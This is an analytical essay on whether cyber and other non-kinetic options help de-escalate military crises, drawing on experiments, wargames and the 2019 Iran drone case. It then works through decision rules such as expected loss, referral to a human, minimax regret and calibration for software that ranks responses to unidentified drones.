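Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen, political scientists who study cyber conflict, argue that cyber operations give leaders a way to de-escalate a crisis. A leader under pressure to answer an attack can disrupt a rival's computers. Because nobody dies and both governments can deny that anything happened, neither has to respond again. The research organisation interface calls this idea "pressure relief", meaning limited action that defuses tension without changing the underlying dispute.

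Valeriano and Jensen, in *De-escalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology*, tested the idea on 400 people, of whom 213 were students, 100 were in the military and 40 worked on foreign policy in government. Each received a packet, modelled on American National Security Council briefings, about a crisis between two invented nuclear powers. The researchers randomly varied whether the rival seemed to be using cyber operations and whether the participant's own side had cyber options. Participants gave their preferred response and chose three actions from a list. The preferred responses were as follows, with 100 people in each row.

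| Rival using cyber operations | Own cyber options | De-escalate | Respond in proportion | Escalate | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 41 | 51 | 5 | 3 |
| Yes | No | 44 | 46 | 3 | 7 |
| No | Yes | 57 | 35 | 7 | 1 |
| No | No | 28 | 67 | 5 | 0 |

Only 20 of the 400 participants wanted to escalate, 12 with cyber options and 8 without. When the rival showed no sign of hacking, de-escalation was about twice as common with cyber options as without them, 57 against 28. When the rival was already hacking, the difference disappeared. If cyber options do help calm a crisis, they may not do so in the crises that matter most to a modern military, in which both sides are in each other's networks from the start.

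Participants with cyber options were also less likely to choose severe actions. Valeriano and Jensen scored every action on a six-step scale from mild to severe, and 28 percent of participants with cyber options picked at least one action from the upper half, compared with 49 percent of those without. Some replaced a conventional threat with a cyber one. In the group with cyber options and no hacking by the rival, seven people replaced a military action in this way. Four of them chose to exploit the personal data of individual soldiers, through identity theft or fraud for example, instead of sending ships and aircraft on a show of force. The researchers gave these two actions the same score, but soldiers who lost their savings, and their government, might consider the data exploitation more severe.

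Jensen and Valeriano also presented an invented crisis to the general public in a survey for the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019). The survey collected 2,993 usable responses from adults in the United States, Russia and Israel. Escalation was the least popular posture in all three countries, chosen by 9.9 percent of Americans, 15.8 percent of Russians and 5.5 percent of Israelis. Cyber options made little difference to the share who wanted to de-escalate. That share was about 53 percent with cyber options and 49 percent without them in Russia, 45 percent with and 49 percent without in Israel, and about 39 percent either way in the United States. Across the three countries combined, the number of people who chose to de-escalate was almost exactly the same with and without cyber options.

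This is decent evidence that offering cyber options doesn't make people more warlike, and weak evidence that it makes them more peaceful. The options did change how some people responded. Among Americans who wanted a proportional response, 110 chose a show of military force when they had no cyber options, compared with 66 when they did.

The survey also shows why cyber operations are not necessarily mild. Respondents who wanted to escalate by cyber means could choose to attack the rival's nuclear command system. Eight Americans and 24 Russians did, and it was the most popular cyber choice among the Russians, although the numbers are small and the differences between the options were not statistically significant. Classifying every cyber operation as "non-kinetic, low risk" would put such an attack in the same category as defacing a website.

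### Whether the results apply to a real crisis

Michael Fischerkeller, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, thinks these studies provide little evidence about de-escalation. In *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Crises?*, Fischerkeller (2021) points out that participants stated their posture before they saw any options. Those who already wanted to de-escalate then tended to pick cyber actions that the researchers had labelled de-escalatory. Nobody played the targeted country, so the studies could not show how it would react. Valeriano and Jensen had conceded that this question remained open.

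His point about the order of the questions also makes the gap between 57 and 28 hard to interpret. Valeriano and Jensen describe the preferred response in their 400-person experiment as an initial reaction, which people gave before reviewing the list of actions. If so, the list cannot have caused the gap, which must come from something else in the packets or from chance. The figures of 28 and 49 percent are more reliable, because people chose those actions with the list in front of them. But they still depend on how the researchers scored the actions, and the other side in a real crisis might judge them differently.

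Fischerkeller makes a related objection to the evidence from past cyber incidents. Valeriano, Jensen and Ryan Maness had collected incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2014 and found that they did not tend to escalate into crisis or war. But rivals hack each other on ordinary days, when neither expects an attack. In a crisis, leaders think something vital is at stake, war is close and they have little time. By one count that Fischerkeller cites, only 23 percent of militarised disputes between states included a crisis, and he finds that none of the cyber disputes in the dataset meets the definition of one. When he wrote, no two nuclear-armed peers had used cyber operations against each other during a militarised crisis.

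In wargames, American officials have been wary of using offensive cyber operations. Jacquelyn Schneider reviewed six strategic games that the Naval War College ran from 2011 to 2016, each with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders. In five of the six, players launched offensive cyber operations only after striking with conventional weapons. They repeatedly said that hacking could lead to nuclear war, and one explained that "this is cyber—it's different psychologically".

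These players were showing restraint, so the games are consistent with the finding that cyber options rarely make people escalate. They are much harder to reconcile with the idea that cyber operations offer an off-ramp. Officials who would rather bomb a target than hack it do not see hacking as the milder choice, and a way out of a war is of little use if people take it only after the bombing has started. The results may differ partly because Valeriano and Jensen offered a graded list that included very mild actions, while players who hear "offensive cyber operation" may imagine a blackout.

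Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan have developed the most careful version of the optimistic view. Their article *Cyber Operations, Accommodative Signaling, and the De-Escalation of International Crises* (2022) treats cyber operations as a possible way for a state to signal to a rival that it wants to stop. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Exploring the Cyber Dimension of the Current U.S.-Iran Crisis* applies the idea to that crisis and adds that cyber operations do this best alongside other signals. "Accommodative" is a loose term here, because a government that wipes a database instead of bombing a barracks has used less force but has not conceded anything.

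The political scientist Fiona Cunningham replied to the Lonergans in *Accommodative Signaling in Cyberspace and the Role of Risk* (2022), and they answered her that December in *Cyber Operations and Signaling*. Risk is a problem for any theory of this kind because a rival can ignore a signal that risks nothing, but one that might accidentally shut down a hospital would hardly look like a wish for peace. The sender needs an operation whose risk falls between these extremes, and has to judge from outside how the target will see it.

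### A lost drone and a lost crew

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied restraint by the side that has just been attacked. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Jensen and Valeriano cite the jet as a case in which Russia answered with cyber attacks and economic threats instead of military force. That is true of Russia's response to Turkey itself, but it omits the bombing of Turkey's allies in Syria.

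For *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly divided them into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response to a scenario in which the fictional state of Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, and three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died. The scenarios were otherwise identical.

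None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike. They proposed protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. All three crewed-aircraft teams recommended strikes, two against Katunia's military facilities and one against any forces that got in the way of recovering the bodies. Seven teams is a very small sample, but if the type of aircraft had made no difference and three teams would have recommended strikes anyway, the chance that all three would be in the crewed group is 1 in 35, or about 3 percent.

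The discussions help explain why teams responded differently to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. Drone teams joked about the loss, and one officer concluded, "We are not going to war over a Predator." But they worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks, so they looked for ways to show resolve without killing anyone. On the crewed-aircraft teams, an army colonel said "the gloves are off", and others argued that an embargo would look weak after American deaths. Even these teams tried to limit the damage, for instance by targeting a hangar because fewer people were likely to be inside.

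Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers about a similar scenario, asking them to choose from five responses that ranged from no action to a limited air strike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued. This suggests that they were reacting to more than deaths, and saw shooting at a person as graver than shooting at a machine.

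The games had no opposing team and involved only Americans with military experience, who don't face voters. Lin-Greenberg also expects restraint to weaken if an enemy keeps shooting drones down, especially when the owner has only a few. Restraint after the loss of a drone can also encourage more attacks. In another of his wargames, players were more willing to shoot at a rival's drones when they expected little retaliation. His later book, *The Remote Revolution* (2025), develops the argument that drones make governments more willing to use military force but also help keep the resulting confrontations small.

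None of this shows that non-kinetic responses calm a crisis, because Lin-Greenberg varied who was at risk and let the teams decide how to respond. An uncrewed response is not necessarily non-kinetic. A drone that fires a missile puts none of its owner's people in danger but may kill a dozen of the enemy's. An aircraft that only listens to radio signals destroys nothing, but it can have a large crew. In April 2001, an American plane of that kind collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 Americans for 11 days, which turned an accident into a crisis between the two governments. A program that scores options therefore needs separate entries for the danger to its own side's people, the danger to the other side's people and the physical damage.

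### Iran and the American drone, June 2019

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4, a surveillance drone about the size of an airliner. Attacks on tankers in and around the Gulf had continued for weeks, and the United States had sent ships, bombers and troops. It said the drone was over international waters, while Iran said it was in Iranian airspace. Published estimates of the drone's price range from $130 million to about $220 million.

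President Trump ordered air strikes in response and then stopped them, by his account ten minutes before they were due. A general had told him that about 150 people would die, and he wrote that this was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". He also said it would have made a big difference if anyone had been on board. An Iranian commander claimed that his forces could have shot down a crewed American patrol plane nearby, with 35 people on it, but chose not to. If that is true, both governments distinguished between crewed and uncrewed aircraft, as Lin-Greenberg's players did.

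Two days later American newspapers, citing unnamed officials, reported that US Cyber Command had attacked Iranian military computers. Valeriano and Jensen (2019), in *How cyber operations can help manage crisis escalation with Iran*, described two covert operations that seemed to be aimed at missile sites and command systems. Officials later said one operation had damaged a database Iran used to choose tankers to attack, but Iran's telecommunications minister said no cyber attack had succeeded. Washington also imposed sanctions on Iran's leaders. The two countries did not go to war that summer.

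The case shows that a government can lose a very expensive aircraft and respond without killing anyone, and that its adversary may not hit back at once. Valeriano and Jensen also suggest that the cyber operations helped pull the two states back from war, but the evidence for that is thin. Trump said he called off the strikes because of the number of people they would kill, and he might have done so with no cyber operation available. The *Washington Post*'s sources said that the operation had been in preparation for weeks and that the Pentagon had proposed it after the attacks on the tankers, so it was not devised as a substitute for the cancelled strikes. The sanctions and further threats came at around the same time, and Iran may not have wanted to escalate further anyway. With one crisis and several possible causes, nobody can tell which mattered.

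The length of the calm is also open to dispute. Valeriano and Jensen's timeline goes straight from June to late December. In between, Iran seized a British-flagged tanker, and in September drones and missiles hit a major Saudi oil plant, an attack the United States blamed on Iran. On 27 December a rocket killed an American contractor in Iraq. The United States bombed an Iranian-backed militia and then killed General Qasem Soleimani, and Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq, injuring more than 100 American troops. Valeriano and Jensen treat June and December as two linked crises. Someone who counts them as one would say the June response delayed a violent exchange by six months. December still fits Lin-Greenberg's argument, because this time an American had died and the United States responded with air strikes.

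### What makes a non-kinetic act calming or alarming

One of the reported operations in June 2019 disabled missile systems and, as Valeriano and Jensen observe, left Iran more vulnerable to air attack. They regard this as a signal of what might come next. But an Iranian officer whose system had stopped working could reasonably have concluded that bombers were already on their way. The same act can reassure or frighten the target, depending on whether the target expects the effects to end, sees what happened, understands why, and can live without what it has lost.

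American military doctrine holds that effects that friendly forces can recall or end may carry less risk of retaliation. Herbert Lin and Max Smeets, who study cyber conflict, add that a target may be more willing to back down if it can return to the previous situation. Fischerkeller's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* (2021) argues that this reasoning fails in a crisis. Schelling and Kahn both held that a state gains an advantage by leaving its opponent with the last clear chance to avoid disaster. A side that can undo its move keeps that chance for itself and looks less committed.

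The two views concern different aims. A move that Blue can take back is weaker if Blue wants to force Red to give way, but being able to take it back is the reason to choose it if Blue wants to avoid starting a war over a lost weather drone. Restraint under uncertainty has the second aim, so the case for reversible acts survives Fischerkeller's objection there. However, Red has to know that the effects will end, a condition designers could easily overlook. Otherwise, a radar crew whose screens go blank can't tell whether the outage will end in five minutes or last through a bombing raid.

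Secrecy helps a rival save face, since Iran's minister could deny that anything had happened. But a secret operation can't send a message if nobody notices it, and it sends the wrong message if the target blames a faulty server. A public operation is clearer, but it makes it harder for the other government to let the matter drop. The best option is probably an act that the rival's leaders recognise but their public doesn't have to hear about, with a private message explaining it. Software can carry out the act within seconds, but the message requires a working channel between the two governments and a sender whom the rival's leaders will believe.

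Intent is hardest to read in computer networks. A contributor to an Atlantic Council discussion notes that often only the operator's intent separates reconnaissance from attack. A tool used to copy files may later be able to delete them. An attack's effects can also surprise the attacker, for three reasons that Fischerkeller cites from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Charles Glaser. A complicated system may fail in unexpected ways, malicious code may spread to other networks, and local physical damage may cascade, as when a fault in a small power grid brings down a larger one. A victim that might accept such damage as an accident in calmer times is more likely to suspect that it was deliberate during a crisis.

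The danger is greatest when the network has a nuclear role. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, uses the word "entanglement" for the ways nuclear and conventional forces depend on each other, including through shared systems. An early-warning satellite may watch for both nuclear and conventional missiles, and the same radio network may carry orders to both kinds of unit. Blue might break into such a network just to monitor Red's conventional forces. If Red discovers the intrusion, it can't tell whether Blue is reading its messages or preparing to block a launch order. War on the Rocks' *Cyber Signaling and Nuclear Deterrence* summarises Acton's concern that a state in this position may feel it has to use its weapons or lose them. Red could reach that point even if nothing has exploded and Blue never intended an attack.

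An article in War on the Rocks argues that this path to nuclear war may be exaggerated, and that cyber operations are less dangerous to use against nuclear forces than bombing missiles or shooting down satellites. According to the article, the greater danger is that governments will send deliberately ambiguous cyber signals during a nuclear crisis. The comparison with bombing is fair, but a careful government might well approve an intrusion that its software lists as non-kinetic and reversible, while it would never bomb a launch site as a gesture of restraint. Cunningham and Ben Buchanan examine this kind of preparation as an escalation risk between China and the United States in a book on cyber instability edited by Chesney, Shires and Smeets.

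In practice, Blue may not know what Red uses a system for. A jammer aimed at a drone's control link interrupts one flight. The same jammer aimed at a radar may blind a battery that protects an airfield, or part of the network that warns Red's leaders of a nuclear attack. Both would appear on a list of options as electronic attacks that use no explosives and can be switched off. To rank them properly, the software would need a record of each target's purpose, and would have to treat a missing entry as a reason not to attack.

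## Decision rules that prefer reversible action under uncertainty

A program that ranks options also needs a rule for choosing among them when nobody is sure what is approaching. If striking a harmless object does far more damage than jamming it, a program designed only to keep losses low will often choose to jam, even without an instruction to be peaceful. But small changes in its inputs can make the same program recommend a strike.

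### What an alarm is worth

Suppose 1 contact in 1,000 is hostile, and a detector raises an alarm for 99 percent of hostile contacts and 1 percent of harmless ones. Among 100,000 contacts, there would be 99 alarms for hostile contacts and 999 for harmless ones. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, so a contact that sets off an alarm has about a 9 percent chance of being hostile. That is about 90 times the chance before the alarm, which is a good reason to look more closely but not a good reason to shoot.

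If 1 contact in 10 is hostile, the same alarm from the same detector means a 92 percent chance that the contact is hostile. Someone has to estimate that starting rate, but people guess badly when they are nervous, and a crew that starts too high will overrate every alarm. The Moscow Times' *Majority of Reported Drone Incidents in Europe Not Linked to Russia* (2025) describes a review by the Dutch newspaper Trouw of about 60 drone sightings in 11 countries between August and November 2025. Only four involved confirmed Russian drones, though the Swedish and Danish prime ministers had both suggested that Russia could be responsible for suspected flights over Scandinavia. Another 11 sightings were not drones, The Moscow Times adds, and according to NL Times, witnesses sometimes mistook stars or helicopters for drones. Most of the sightings remain unexplained, so four is a minimum, and reports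 from the public are not the same as radar contacts near a warship.

A second detector helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If 1 contact in 1,000 is hostile, a second, independent alarm raises the chance that a contact is hostile from 9 percent to 91 percent. If half of the harmless objects that fool the first detector also fool the second, the second alarm raises that chance to only 16 percent. Two radars of the same model tracking the same flock of birds may provide little more evidence than one.

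### A drone and a ship

In February 2026 a US Navy fighter shot down an Iranian drone that was flying toward the aircraft carrier *Abraham Lincoln* in the Arabian Sea. US Central Command said that the drone's intent was "unclear" and that it kept coming despite "de-escalatory measures" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In a simplified, hypothetical version, a ship's crew can strike an unidentified drone, jam it or wait. The losses are in arbitrary units and include everything the crew's government cares about.

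| Action | Loss if the drone is hostile | Loss if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | 5 | 200 |
| Jam | 25 | 10 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 |

The expected-loss rule chooses the action with the lowest average loss. If p is the chance that the drone is hostile, the averages are:

- Strike: 5p + 200(1 − p) = 200 − 195p
- Jam: 25p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 15p
- Wait: 100p

Jamming beats waiting when 10 + 15p is less than 100p, so when p is above 10/85, or about 0.12. Striking beats jamming when 200 − 195p is less than 10 + 15p, so when p is above 190/210, or about 0.90. Under this rule, the crew should jam when p is between 0.12 and 0.90 and strike only above that. With the detector described earlier, the crew should wait after one alarm, when p is 0.09, and strike after two independent alarms, when p is 0.91.

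In the table, the best action is to strike if the drone is hostile and to leave it alone if it is harmless. Jamming is the best choice only because the crew doesn't know which is true, so anything that overstates the program's certainty also weakens its restraint.

The preference for jamming also depends on how well the jammer works. Suppose jamming often fails against a real attack, so its loss in that case is 80 instead of 25 and its average loss is 10 + 70p. Jamming then beats waiting only when p is above 10/30, or 0.33, and striking beats jamming when p is above 190/265, or 0.72. At p = 0.8, a crew should jam if its jammer is good and fire if it is poor. If the loss from jamming during a real attack rises above about 95, jamming is never the best choice, and the recommendation switches directly from waiting to striking at p = 0.68. A navy that wants restrained software therefore has a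 practical reason to spend money on good jammers.

### Referring the decision to a person

A program can also abstain, passing the case to a human instead of deciding. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) traces the idea to C. K. Chow, who worked out in the 1950s when a machine that reads printed characters should reject one instead of guessing. Usually, the program acts only if its confidence is above a threshold that depends on how bad an error would be. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, give a simple case in which a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and an abstention scores 0. With confidence c, the expected score for answering is c − λ(1 − c), which is above 0 only when c is above λ/(1 + λ). The threshold is 0.91 for a penalty of 10 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100.

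For the drone, suppose that referring the decision to the officer carries an expected loss of 15, counting the delay and the officer's mistakes. The program should then refer whenever its best action has an expected loss above 15, which happens when p is between 0.33 and 0.95. It would jam without referral between 0.12 and 0.33, and strike without referral above 0.95 unless its orders forbid that. The best action's expected loss is never more than about 24. If several drones arrive at once and the officer falls behind, the expected loss from a referral may exceed 24. The program would then stop referring decisions, even though nobody has changed the rule.

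Abstaining is also less neutral here than in character recognition, because the drone keeps flying while the officer thinks. The designer has to choose what the ship does in the meantime. If the ship fires by default after 30 seconds without an answer, the program hasn't really left the decision to the officer.

Language models are poor at applying such thresholds. Wang and colleagues asked models difficult questions, told them the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged up to 100, and let them abstain. The models answered almost everything, even when told to use their confidence to decide. The researchers then applied the λ/(1 + λ) rule themselves, using each model's reported confidence, and scores improved for all ten models on the hardest set of questions. But with penalties of 10 or more, all ten averages were still below zero, so abstaining on every question would have scored better.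 These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), however, found that confidence predicted abstention in all four models it tested. The two findings are compatible if a model abstains more often on questions it finds harder but doesn't raise its confidence threshold for answering when errors would do more harm. *I-CALM* (2026), which tests whether stating the payoffs in the prompt helps, also notes that training on human preferences can make models express too much confidence. For a weapon, it is safer to keep the threshold in ordinary code outside the model, where engineers can inspect it.

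### Choosing without a probability

The rules so far need a value for p, which the crew may not have. Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, doesn't need one. An action's regret is its loss minus the loss of the best action in the same situation. If the drone is hostile, striking is best, so jamming has a regret of 20 and waiting has a regret of 95. If the drone is harmless, waiting is best, so jamming has a regret of 10 and striking has a regret of 200. The rule picks the action whose worst regret is smallest. The worst regrets are 200 for striking, 95 for waiting and 20 for jamming, so it picks jamming. It still picks jamming with the poor jammer, which raises jamming's worst regret to 75.

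This rule is attractive when the crew has no idea how common attacks are, but it doesn't use the evidence that the crew does have. Under the rule, the crew would jam all 1,000 contacts to deal with the one that is hostile. Before any alarm, when p is 0.001, the average loss is about 10 from jamming and 0.1 from waiting.

Minimax regret favored restraint in the original case only because the loss from a mistaken strike was set at 200. If that loss were 15, perhaps because the drone was cheap, had nobody on board and was flying over empty sea, the worst regret from striking would be 15, lower than the 20 for jamming. The rule would then select a strike against every contact, however unlikely it was to be hostile.

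### The value of another look

A crew that waits or jams can usually still strike a minute later, but it can't undo a strike. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed a similar choice in 1974, whether to develop wild land that nobody could restore afterwards. They found that a slightly better average outcome isn't enough to justify an irreversible action, because taking the action also gives up the chance to act on what people learn later.

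Suppose another minute of tracking would show for certain whether the drone is hostile, but would add 10 to the loss if it is, because the drone would be closer. The expected loss from looking first is then 15p, since the crew strikes a hostile drone at a loss of 15 and leaves a harmless one alone. Looking first is better than jamming or waiting at any value of p, and better than striking immediately until p reaches 200/210, or about 0.95, so the option to look again raises the threshold for striking immediately from 0.90 to 0.95.

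If the extra minute adds 30 instead, the crew should look first only when p is below 0.5. It should jam when p is between 0.5 and 0.90, and strike when p is higher. This rule recommends force when delay adds a large loss, and also when nothing the crew could learn would change its choice. If the second look is right nine times in ten, it cuts the expected loss from about 15 to 8 when p is 0.95, before counting the loss from delay. But when p starts at 0.999, a report of "harmless" lowers it only to 0.99, so the crew would strike anyway and has no reason to wait.

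A radio warning can give the crew more information about an approaching drone. If the drone turns away, the crew has learned something and given up little. If it keeps coming, as the one near the *Abraham Lincoln* did, that is weaker evidence of hostile intent than it seems, because a drone that has lost its control link may also keep coming.

A preference for reversible action can still require the program to act, because a missile hit on the ship is as permanent as a strike on the drone. Jamming is also only partly reversible, so the program has to compare how much each action, including waiting, could destroy before the next chance to decide.

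### When the reported probability is wrong

Suppose the true chance of hostility is 0.80 but the program reports 0.95. At 0.80, the expected loss is 22 for jamming and 44 for striking, so the crew should jam. At 0.95, the expected-loss rule recommends a strike. The 15-point overestimate therefore doubles the expected loss, and nothing in the calculation reveals the error. The referral rule also fails, because it stops referring decisions just below 0.95. The rule that allows another look would narrowly catch the error, because its threshold is slightly above 0.95.

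Errors of this size are common when images differ from the training data. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image models on civilian overhead pictures, then added simulated cloud, motion blur and sensor noise. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Among models trained on satellite or aerial imagery, the gap was a few percentage points on clear images and about 40 points under moderate cloud. Under the heaviest cloud, the models were right only about 15 percent of the time, but their confidence was still high enough for them to answer on nearly every image.

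The usual remedies did little. Temperature scaling adjusts a model's confidence to match its record on a set of test images. Engineers normally use clear images for this, and under moderate cloud the error barely changed, from 0.400 to 0.403. A more elaborate method roughly halved the error in severe cloud but tripled it in clear conditions. Having the model abstain on the tenth of answers with the lowest confidence stopped improving accuracy as conditions worsened, because so many of the errors had high confidence. The cloud was simulated, and the researchers trained only a small classifier on top of unchanged models, so a fully retrained military system might do better. But an engineer would probably try the adjustments they tested first.

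A program can be well calibrated on average and still refer the wrong cases to the crew. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that temperature scaling made confidence more accurate on average but didn't improve the choice of which cases to reject. A program that reports an 80 percent chance of hostility for every contact is perfectly calibrated if 80 percent of them are hostile, but the crew can't use its confidence to choose which ones to check.

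Missing information creates a similar problem. When a drone passes behind a cloud bank, the program should become less confident. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) gave Google's Gemini model a third of the usual video frames, and the model's confidence fell only slightly. The paper recommends limits that depend on how much evidence the model has received. A ship's software could withhold a strike recommendation until it has tracked the target for at least ten seconds, whatever the reported probability.

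Some methods go further and are meant to keep errors below a stated limit. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested abstention rules for decisions by language models when conditions had changed. With a 10 percent error limit, a rule that abstained on uncertain cases answered 38 percent of cases with one model and 56 percent with another. Error rates averaged 6.4 and 4.8 percent but exceeded the limit in 5 of 27 tests with the first model and 3 of 27 with the second. With a 5 percent limit, the researchers often had too few test cases to certify any threshold. A military would have the same difficulty, because it has even fewer examples of real attacks.

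More data wouldn't remove the difficulty entirely. *Learning When to Stop* summarises theoretical results showing that no method can guarantee good decisions under every change in conditions unless it makes assumptions about the change or sometimes declines to act. Since the models' confidence is unreliable under such changes, Lehmann and colleagues suggest monitoring the models' internal activity for signs that an image is unlike the training data, but they have not shown that this would fix the calibration.

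### Broken equipment and deceptive opponents

On the night of 21 December 2024, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two American fighters returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. One missile hit a jet, whose crew ejected, and another passed a plane-length or two behind the second jet. Air Force Times (2025), drawing on the Navy's investigation, reports that the ship's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles. The Houthis in Yemen had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times, so the crew had reason to expect missiles. The system that identifies friendly aircraft had been failing for weeks, and the data link between ships and jets had gone down for about three hours that evening, but the crew believed both were working. The investigators concluded that the decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps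 during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*.

The same kind of arithmetic shows why the false belief mattered. Suppose 1 contact in 5 is hostile and hostile aircraft never send the friendly identification signal. If 99 percent of friendly aircraft do send it, a silent contact has a 96 percent chance of being hostile. If the equipment fails half the time, the chance is only 33 percent. Given the losses in the table, a strike is the better choice at 96 percent, and a reversible response is better at 33 percent. A program that calculated the 96 percent figure correctly would still be wrong if it had no information that the equipment was faulty. It should receive the condition of its sensors as an input and lower its confidence when that information is missing.

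An opponent can produce such errors on purpose. Probasco and colleagues note that some adversaries are good at deception and that all try to hide their most valuable weapons, which are often the rarest. The training data therefore contains few examples of the weapons the crew most needs to recognise. An attacker could keep p low by flying a drone at the speed and along the route of a survey drone. A third party that wanted a war could make a harmless drone look hostile. More data about ordinary traffic wouldn't prevent either deception, because the deceiver can study ordinary traffic too.

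Opponents can also make the restrained option less useful. In Ukraine, both sides fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot and so have no radio link to jam. If Red learns that Blue's ships prefer to jam, it will send drones of this kind, and Blue's loss from jamming a real attack will rise from 25 toward 100. Blue's software has to detect the change quickly, or it will keep recommending a jammer that no longer protects the ship.

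### Who decides what a mistake costs

The losses in the table are value judgments that sensor data can't settle, and the recommendation is very sensitive to them. If the loss for a mistaken strike is 50 instead of 200, the threshold for force falls from 0.90 to 0.67. If it is 1,000, the threshold rises to 0.98. A sailor's family and an airline flying nearby would probably choose different numbers.

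Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun, who study the ethics of war, note in *From Jus ad Bellum to Jus ad Vim* (2013) that many scholars regard proportionality, the principle that harm should not be excessive for the aim, as imprecise. They warn that confidence in incomplete calculations can make war easier to start. A designer can at least run the calculation with several sets of losses. At p = 0.5, jamming is best whether the loss from a mistaken strike is set at 50, 200 or 1,000, so people who disagree about that loss can still agree on what to do. At p = 0.8, the best action depends on which loss is used, and the program should report that the choice rests on a value judgment.

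The most important part of the 200 may be the chance that a mistake starts a war. Suppose a war counts as a loss of 100,000 on the same scale, and striking the drone makes war more likely than jamming it does, whoever owns the drone. If the difference in probability is more than 1 in 5,000, it adds more than 20 to the expected loss from every strike, and jamming is better even when the drone is certainly hostile. But failing to stop a hostile drone could also start a war, if it damaged a ship and killed sailors. The choice can therefore depend more on a tiny probability that nobody has measured than on all the sensor data.

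### Estimating the probability of escalation

Brunstetter and Braun proposed the probability of escalation as a test for *jus ad vim*, the justice of using force short of war. A limited strike, such as a drone attack or a raid, may be justified partly because it avoids the destruction of a war. A strike that is likely to lead to war loses that justification and has to meet the stricter standards for going to war. They wanted governments to repeat the assessment as circumstances changed, but admitted that in practice the test is "plagued by ambiguity".

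*On the Redundancy of Jus ad Vim* (2016) replies that the traditional principles of just war already cover limited force, so it needs no principles of its own. A programmer who thinks limited force does need its own principles would make escalation risk a separate test that could rule out a strike, while one who agrees with the paper could include that risk in the losses as one more harm. Both designs need an estimate of the risk. The second is simpler, but it allows a large enough expected benefit to outweigh any risk of war.

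The program also needs a definition of what it is supposed to predict. According to The Strategy Bridge, Brunstetter's later book defines escalation as crossing the line from limited force to war and excludes a gradual exchange of blows. The American and Iranian strikes of December 2019 and January 2020 may not count as escalation under that definition, but they clearly do under the broader one used for crisis management. Two teams training software on the same history could label that episode differently and get different probabilities.

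History also contains few comparable cases. Suppose a researcher found 30 similar drone shootdowns, none of which led to war. She could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the chance of war was below about 10 percent. To show that it was below 1 in 5,000, she would need about 15,000 cases without a war. Even 30 would be hard to find, because shootdowns differ in the rivals, weapons and stakes involved, as Turkey's destruction of a Russian drone in 2015 and Iran's destruction of an American one in 2019 did.

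Probasco and colleagues compare this kind of forecasting with weather forecasting. Meteorologists have huge amounts of data and understand the physics, yet their forecasts are reliable for only about a week. Forecasters of uprisings have hundreds of examples at most and no physical laws. Simulated crises can't make up for this, because a simulation is only as good as its designer's understanding of how governments behave. The same researchers are much more confident in predictions of where a ballistic missile will land. A ship's software might therefore predict the drone's path very well and still give a worthless estimate of how Tehran would respond to its loss.

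An adversary can change its behaviour once it sees how Blue uses its forecasts. If Red learns that Blue holds back whenever its program predicts escalation, Red has a reason to look ready to escalate. If past shootdowns stayed contained because both sides consulted for a day before responding, they are weak evidence about a crisis in which software responds in a minute. A forecast can also fail because Blue's own aims grow. Brunstetter and Braun give the example of Libya in 2011, where NATO began with a no-fly zone to protect civilians and ended up pursuing a change of regime. A model of how the Libyan government would respond to a no-fly zone might have missed that change in NATO's aims.

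In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, Renic (2026) argues that more data alone cannot resolve uncertainty in war, because will, morale and luck affect its course and no one can give them reliable values. He points out that Russian and Western experts widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly in 2022. He also fears that a system offering military options will encourage leaders to act when they should hold back, much as goalkeepers facing a penalty tend to dive rather than stay where they are. He concedes that software doesn't panic or seek revenge, and that it can examine far more information than a frightened leader can.

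His examples show that forecasting war is hard. Most of the failures he describes are human, so they don't show that software would do worse, though they suggest it could repeat the same mistakes. A model that compared tanks, aircraft and budgets in February 2022 would probably have produced the same forecast as the experts. The case against relying on a precise probability of escalation is strong, and stronger than the case against using software to think about escalation at all.

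A program can, for instance, calculate the probability at which its recommendation would change without forecasting how the adversary will behave. In the drone case, it could report that, given the stated losses, jamming is better than striking if a strike raises the probability of war by more than 1 in 5,000. Officials would then judge whether the real increase is above or below that figure, which is easier than estimating it exactly. Probasco and colleagues similarly prefer reporting that unrest followed certain warning signs in 90 percent of past cases to reporting a 90 percent chance of an uprising. The program should also report the number of past cases, because the 90 percent figure could be based on as few as ten.

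## Rules of engagement and legal limits written as software constraints

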